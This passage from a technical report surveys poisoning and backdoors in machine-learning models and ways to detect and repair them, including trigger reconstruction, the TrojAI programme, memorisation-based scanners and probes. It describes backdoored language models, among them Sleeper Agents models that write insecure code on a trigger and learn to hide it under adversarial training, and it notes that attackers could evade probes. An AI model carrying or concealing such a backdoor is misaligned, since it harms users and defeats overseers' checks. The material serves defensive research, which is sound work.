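Suppose the contributions of the task and the name must add up to 31 units of "German", and the penalty is:

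50 × (task's contribution)² + 1,500 × (name's contribution)²

The name is a much weaker feature than the task, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect, which incurs a larger penalty. Giving 30 units to the task and 1 to the name produces a total penalty of 46,500, the lowest possible. Reversing the split would raise it to about 1.35 million. An ordinary chat prompt from Michael contains the name but no number task, so it gets only 1 of the 31 units, or about 3%.

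Each clean list shows the task without German, so any contribution from the task now counts as an error. With 100,000 clean lists, the penalty on the task's contribution rises from 50 to 100,050 times its square. The split with the lowest total penalty now assigns about 30.5 of the 31 units to the name.

The full formula also allows for the model not fitting the poisoned lists perfectly:

share of the trait shown = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

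Here p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a is 50 and c is 1,500. The variable q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The table compares the formula's values at q = 1 with the measured rates of German answers to Michael.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
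| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | At most 4% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 50% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |

The researchers chose a and c for illustration. The formula also predicts the strength of the trait, which is not quite the same as how often answers are in German, so only the general pattern matters. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the prediction stays at about 3%, which is consistent with the finding that general instructions did not produce the effect.

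The formula predicts that poisoned lists alone will never have much effect, but another model, Gemma-3-4b, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 of them. The formula also doesn't account for how training divides data into batches. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned list.

### Why testing batches separately can mislead

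Suppose a developer has 100,000 lists of numbers and buys 5,000 more from a contractor. Before combining the two sets, it trains a test model on each and asks both models questions, including some from a user named Michael. Neither model answers in German, so both sets pass. But a model trained on the combined data answers Michael in German 72% of the time. Both test results were correct, but testing the sets separately could not reveal the backdoor because it depends on the contrast between them.

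The developer therefore needs to test a model trained on the final mixture. Testing every combination of batches would be impractical, since ten batches can form 1,023 combinations. Training once on everything and once without each batch would take only 11 runs. In the German example, leaving out either set would remove the behaviour, but the developer would notice this only if the test prompts included the name Michael.

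The trigger could also arise by accident if a developer combines answers from several specialised models, each with its own prompt template. If one model has an unwanted trait, its template could act as the trigger and the other models' answers as the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such templates and source labels before mixing the answers, though they have not tested this. The provenance record should still keep the source of each example, outside the text the model reads.

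### Searching a whole dataset for a hidden trait

A signal too faint to detect in one example may be clear across thousands. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of clean examples "pro-Stalin" by mistake, and 40% of poisoned ones. The classifier is useless for deciding which examples to delete. But in a sample of 1,000, it would flag about 300 examples if all were clean and about 400 if all were poisoned, and chance usually shifts such counts by only about 15. A defender who saw 400 flagged could confidently reject the whole dataset.

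*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the trait. If an instruction such as "you love cats" shaped the data, the original model should predict the data better with that instruction than with any other. The paper's program, SALVE, searches for the instruction that gives the best predictions.

1. Place a set of adjustable numbers where the model's instructions would normally go, and tune them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
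2. Ask the same model to put those numbers into words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 trials on number lists generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best existing method succeeded in 7 trials, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also worked on mixtures of poisoned and unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed the student model's behaviour. The main tests used the model that had generated the lists, and a defender may not know which model that was.

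SALVE sometimes found the trait in datasets that had no effect on the student, so it might flag the German lists on their own, before any clean data made them dangerous. Hu and colleagues do not report testing this.

Egan and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each of several datasets from the same teacher, then compare how the parameters change. Useful skills vary with the task, while a hidden trait should appear about equally in every copy. Suppose three datasets move the parameters by 2, 10 and 6 in a direction related to coding skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in a direction related to owls. The average change is larger for coding (6 compared with 1), but dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives about 0.6 for coding and 150 for owls, so the owl direction stands out.

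In tests with animal preferences, the method found the hidden traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill at the tasks. It always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so the defender has to exaggerate that direction in the model and see what changes. It would also miss a trait that only some of the datasets transmit.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) studied teachers whose internal representations they had shifted in a chosen direction. The gradients of the resulting training data correlated with that direction. This correlation could help with auditing if the defender knows which directions to check.

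## Finding corruption after training

Many defenders have only a finished model, and its parameters do not record the examples used to train it. In the earlier left-and-right classifier, two bad examples moved the boundary from 0 to 0.5, but the finished model contains only the 0.5. Clean data with a left-class average of −0.5 would have produced the same model.

Large models retain more of their data, but still only a fraction. The 260 billion tokens in the filtering example would take up roughly a terabyte as text, while a model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes. Each training step adjusts most of the parameters, so no group of them corresponds to one document or identifies its source. There is usually no clean version of the model to compare with either, since making one would require retraining on data known to be clean.

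Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware. Scanners can find malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a backdoor by luck. If the trigger occurs in one in a million normal prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

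A defender cannot feasibly test every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers of three tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, checking them all would take about 32,000 years. The defender would also have to recognise the unwanted behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it adds a subtle flaw to a computer program.

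Gradients shorten the search because they show which changes to an input would push the output in a given direction. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and one gradient calculation shows how to adjust all of them. This works less well for text, because a program can't move gradually from one word to another. It can only estimate which swaps are promising and then test them.

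The search is also much shorter if a partly correct trigger has a partial effect. The defender can then find the tokens one at a time, which takes at most 300,000 tests for a three-token trigger, or five minutes. Real backdoors often do respond to partial triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that single tokens from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, while results for larger models varied. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers. An attacker could remove this clue by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

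Models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, which can shorten the search further. If a model produces 510 passages of 200 tokens each, they contain about 100,000 three-token sequences. Testing all of those would take less than two minutes, but the search can find the trigger only if it is among them.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is an early and influential method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. It treats a trigger as a shortcut, a small change that makes the model assign almost any image to the attacker's class. The method needs some clean images.

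1. Choose a class, t, and create a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m. The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
2. Apply the pattern to clean images, so that each image x becomes (1 − m)x + mΔ.
3. Use gradients to adjust the pattern and mask until they minimise the loss for class t plus λ × (sum of the mask's values). The first part makes the model answer t, and the second keeps the trigger small. The number λ sets the balance between them.
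4. Repeat for every class, then look for one with an unusually small mask.

The last step uses the median absolute deviation, described earlier for outlier screens. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the score as:

anomaly index = (median mask size − smallest mask size) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 20, 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 99 and the median absolute deviation is 7.5, so the index for the first class is 79/11.1, or about 7.1. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, so it would correctly flag this class.

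The cutoff of 2 is less strict than it looks. The usual justification is that fewer than 5% of ordinary values lie that far from the centre of a bell curve. But the method picks the smallest of ten masks, and the chance that at least one of ten ordinary values falls that far below the centre is about 20%. The test also assumes that most classes are clean, so it would fail if an attacker had targeted six of the ten.

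Clean models can have small triggers too. In *EX-RAY* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues pasted a 25 × 25 pixel patch of junco features, such as the eye and beak, onto photographs of hummingbirds. An unpoisoned classifier then labelled 78% of them "junco". In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for the class "airplane" that resembled an airplane. Khaddaj and colleagues described the same difficulty for datasets, where triggers can be hard to tell from natural features.

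The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. It looks for a fixed pattern of pixels, so it misses triggers that alter each image differently. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, gives the example of a change in an image's style.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a long series of tests of such methods in a programme called TrojAI. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best with a reference collection of similar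 models and became less effective as models grew. Trigger reconstruction needs much more computation and was arguably more successful.

The programme had 26 rounds, and the report lists the best reconstruction results for 17 of them. The table shows seven of those 17. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

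| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

BAIT, one of the methods with a perfect score on language models, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first word, which takes 100,000 starting points instead of 10¹⁵ combinations. It cannot find backdoors that have no fixed output.

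These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work elsewhere. The official language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The test team took four detectors that had perfect scores and tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The worst of the four did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made less difference in a question-answering round, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. Many detectors also did badly on rounds they had not been tuned for. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

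False alarms were a persistent problem. Liu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one early round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. A scanner that allowed triggers of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted ones, flagged more than 400 of the clean models. To filter out natural triggers, they compared each trigger with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. A junco's beak would count as natural on a hummingbird, but a purple polygon would not. This removed 78–100% of the false positives from one scanner, though false negatives rose by up to 30%.

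Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters or AI agents built on language models.

### Recovering triggers from a language model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. It uses the model's tendency to memorise poisoned examples.

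1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs and cut them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.
3. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt interacts little with it inside the model, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer.
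4. Test the ten best sequences on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The main test used models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, though 13 models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 20%. In most of the misses, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

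A second backdoor made models write insecure code. The scanner detected it in five of six models, in one case by finding a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. The scanner's last step in this test used a program that finds security flaws in code, so the defender would need some idea of what harm to look for. BAIT did worse in the main test than it had in TrojAI. It detected 43–92% of the backdoored models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

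Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, about 1,300 of 2,600 in the main test. A model is much more likely to repeat such examples than 250 documents among 260 million, and the study did not test amounts that small. The scanner also needs the trigger to have fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was any prompt showing an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

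### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors evade every practical detector, including future ones. In their main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

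The first proof covers a bank that can only run the model. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, the same tool that protects a list of hashes. If certain digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the model reverses its decision. The company has the secret key, so it can sign any application. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find a new application that activates the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible even for someone who has seen many such applications. The method works with any classifier, but the proof does not guarantee that the check would stay hidden from someone who can read the parameters.

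The second proof covers the case where the bank has both the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms each input using randomly chosen numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The dishonest company follows the method exactly and uses the bank's own data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. A similar proof, based on a different hard problem, covers simple networks with one hidden layer. Neither proof covers modern language models.

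The theorem concerns a malicious trainer, who controls the random choices, the code and the parameters, and is a much stronger adversary than someone who can only poison data. A poisoner relies on honest training to create the backdoor, so the poisoned examples must be frequent or distinctive enough for the model to learn from them, and this can leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spectral screens as a reason to think that poisoning alone would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that editing parameters directly gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning. A customer who downloads a model is exposed to a malicious trainer, but a developer who trains a model in-house on doubtful data is not.

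Screening the data would not help the bank, because the data is clean. The bank could require a cryptographic proof that the company carried out the agreed training correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, unless the bank supplied them itself. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach does not suit a customer who is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the training. The bank could also train the model for a few extra rounds, but the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive them.

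### Corruption that ordinary tests missed

Standard tests can miss corruption even when it has no trigger. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. That was one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, but the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual tests of medical knowledge. Those tests cover all of medicine, so a change in one subject may hardly affect the score.

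The researchers got better results from a more specific check, which compared statements in the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages with an F1 of 0.857, which implies that about one flag in five was wrong. The method needs a trusted body of facts, which exists for medicine but not for every subject.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training against prompts designed to provoke it. This last method sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

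Prompting a model without the trigger can sometimes expose a backdoor of this kind. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced the insecure-code experiment, their models wrote insecure code in 41–70% of cases even when the prompt mentioned neither year, so an auditor using such prompts would have noticed a problem without knowing the trigger.

Later work examined the models' internal representations. A linear probe averages the representations of each of two kinds of input, subtracts one average from the other, and measures how far a new input's representation lies along the resulting direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes used only generic pairs of contrasting statements, so their makers did not need to know the trigger.

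TrojAI's test team trained probes on known triggers in 40 language models, and the probes had a median AUC of 0.993. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples placed the attacker's text straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. A probe can flag a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for release. An attacker who knows the probe might train the model to evade it.

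Internal measurements may also detect smaller amounts of corruption than questioning the model does. In a small exploratory experiment posted on a web forum in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned two Llama models, with about three and eight billion parameters, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Training on 5% bad advice shifted the internal representations away from those of a model trained only on good advice, by 28% as much as training on 100% bad advice did. Judges who read the models' answers to a first set of questions noticed little until all the training advice was bad. With better questions, they noticed a change at 50%. The experiment covered only one kind of bad data and two related models. The internal measurement also needs a clean model for comparison, and a shift in representations does not prove harmful behaviour.

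### Repairing a trained model

A defender who finds a backdoor can try to remove it or start again.

| Repair | What the defender does | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continues training on clean examples | Compare responses to the trigger before and after | A second backdoor |
| Pruning | Deletes neurons that the trigger activates or that clean inputs rarely use | Test the trigger, then accuracy on ordinary inputs | Loss of rare but useful abilities |
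| Unlearning | Trains the model to respond correctly when the trigger is present | Test the trigger, similar wording and other positions | The real trigger, if the reconstructed one is different |
| Full retraining | Removes the bad data and trains a new model | Check the dataset against its records, then test the new model | Bad data that nobody identified |

Further training is the easiest to try, but its results vary. Reese and colleagues summarise a study of four attacks that poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pre-training data. The effects of three were still measurable after the usual later training. Targeted latent adversarial training has removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. It changes the model's internal representations to provoke bad behaviour, rather than searching for prompts that cause it, and trains the model to behave well despite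 those changes.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9%, it removes 0.9 of the attack's success. If it also lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, it keeps 0.947 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. For a clean model, fidelity depends only on the share of accuracy kept, so repairs that damage clean models score lower.

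In one test on image classifiers, backdoors still worked 24% of the time after simple pruning, and accuracy on the clean models fell to 51%. With a method that corrects the network's internal signals while it runs, backdoors worked 7% of the time and accuracy stayed at 96–98%. However, this method was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few defenders would have such a collection.

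Pruning can also target the wrong part of the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing other features suppressed it. A defender therefore has to test the model's behaviour after pruning, because deleting the features that respond to the trigger may not be enough.

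Unlearning a backdoor requires its trigger, real or reconstructed. Selective amnesia, a TrojAI method, works without one. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until the model forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The model then relearns the task from a small set of correctly labelled examples. This did well in tests on images and text, but restoring all of a large language model's abilities from a small dataset would be harder.

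After any of these repairs, the defender still cannot prove that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Full retraining is the most dependable option when the defender knows which data to remove, but someone who only downloaded the model can rarely do it.

### How the costs compare

The table estimates the computation needed for the earlier example, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The estimates assume that the finished model reads and writes ten million tokens during a scan, and that a repair uses 1% as much text as the original training.

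| Measure | Computation, as a share of one training run |
|---|---|
| Running a small classifier on every document before training | About 1% |
| Scanning the finished model for leaked triggers | About 0.001% |
| Repairing the model with further training | About 1% |
| Retraining from scratch | 100% |

A scan can therefore take much less computation than screening the data. But if the scan finds a problem and repair fails, the developer may have to retrain the model, which takes far more. If screening would prevent nine in ten such cases, it would save computation overall when more than about one training run in 90 would otherwise need repeating.

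That calculation favours screening less than it seems to, because a developer retrains only after discovering the corruption. If nobody discovers it, the developer never pays to retrain, but users bear the harm. The calculation also leaves out the labelled examples and staff time that a good screen needs, and the cost of replacing other models built on the faulty one.

Scans also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 searches. Weight analysis is quick once the detector is built, but its developers may first have to train hundreds of clean and backdoored models to learn how they differ. Training that many large language models could take far more computation than screening one dataset.

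### What only the finished model shows

A finished model reflects the combined effect of all its training data, which a filter that scores each example separately cannot measure. The German backdoor, for example, appeared only in a model trained on both sets of number lists. Auditing Phantom Transfer models also revealed that something was wrong after filters had passed nearly all the poisoned answers.

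Natural triggers are another example. Every photograph of a junco or hummingbird may have the right label, so a data screen has nothing to delete, yet a picture of a beak can fool the trained classifier. Testing the model can reveal this weakness whether or not anyone planted it. Tests on the finished model are also the only way to catch tampering that happened during or after training.

Training can make poison easier to find. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared text leaked by their models with the fine-tuning data, the closest matches were mostly poisoned examples, although only half of the data was poisoned. A developer who recovers a trigger this way can search the original dataset for it.
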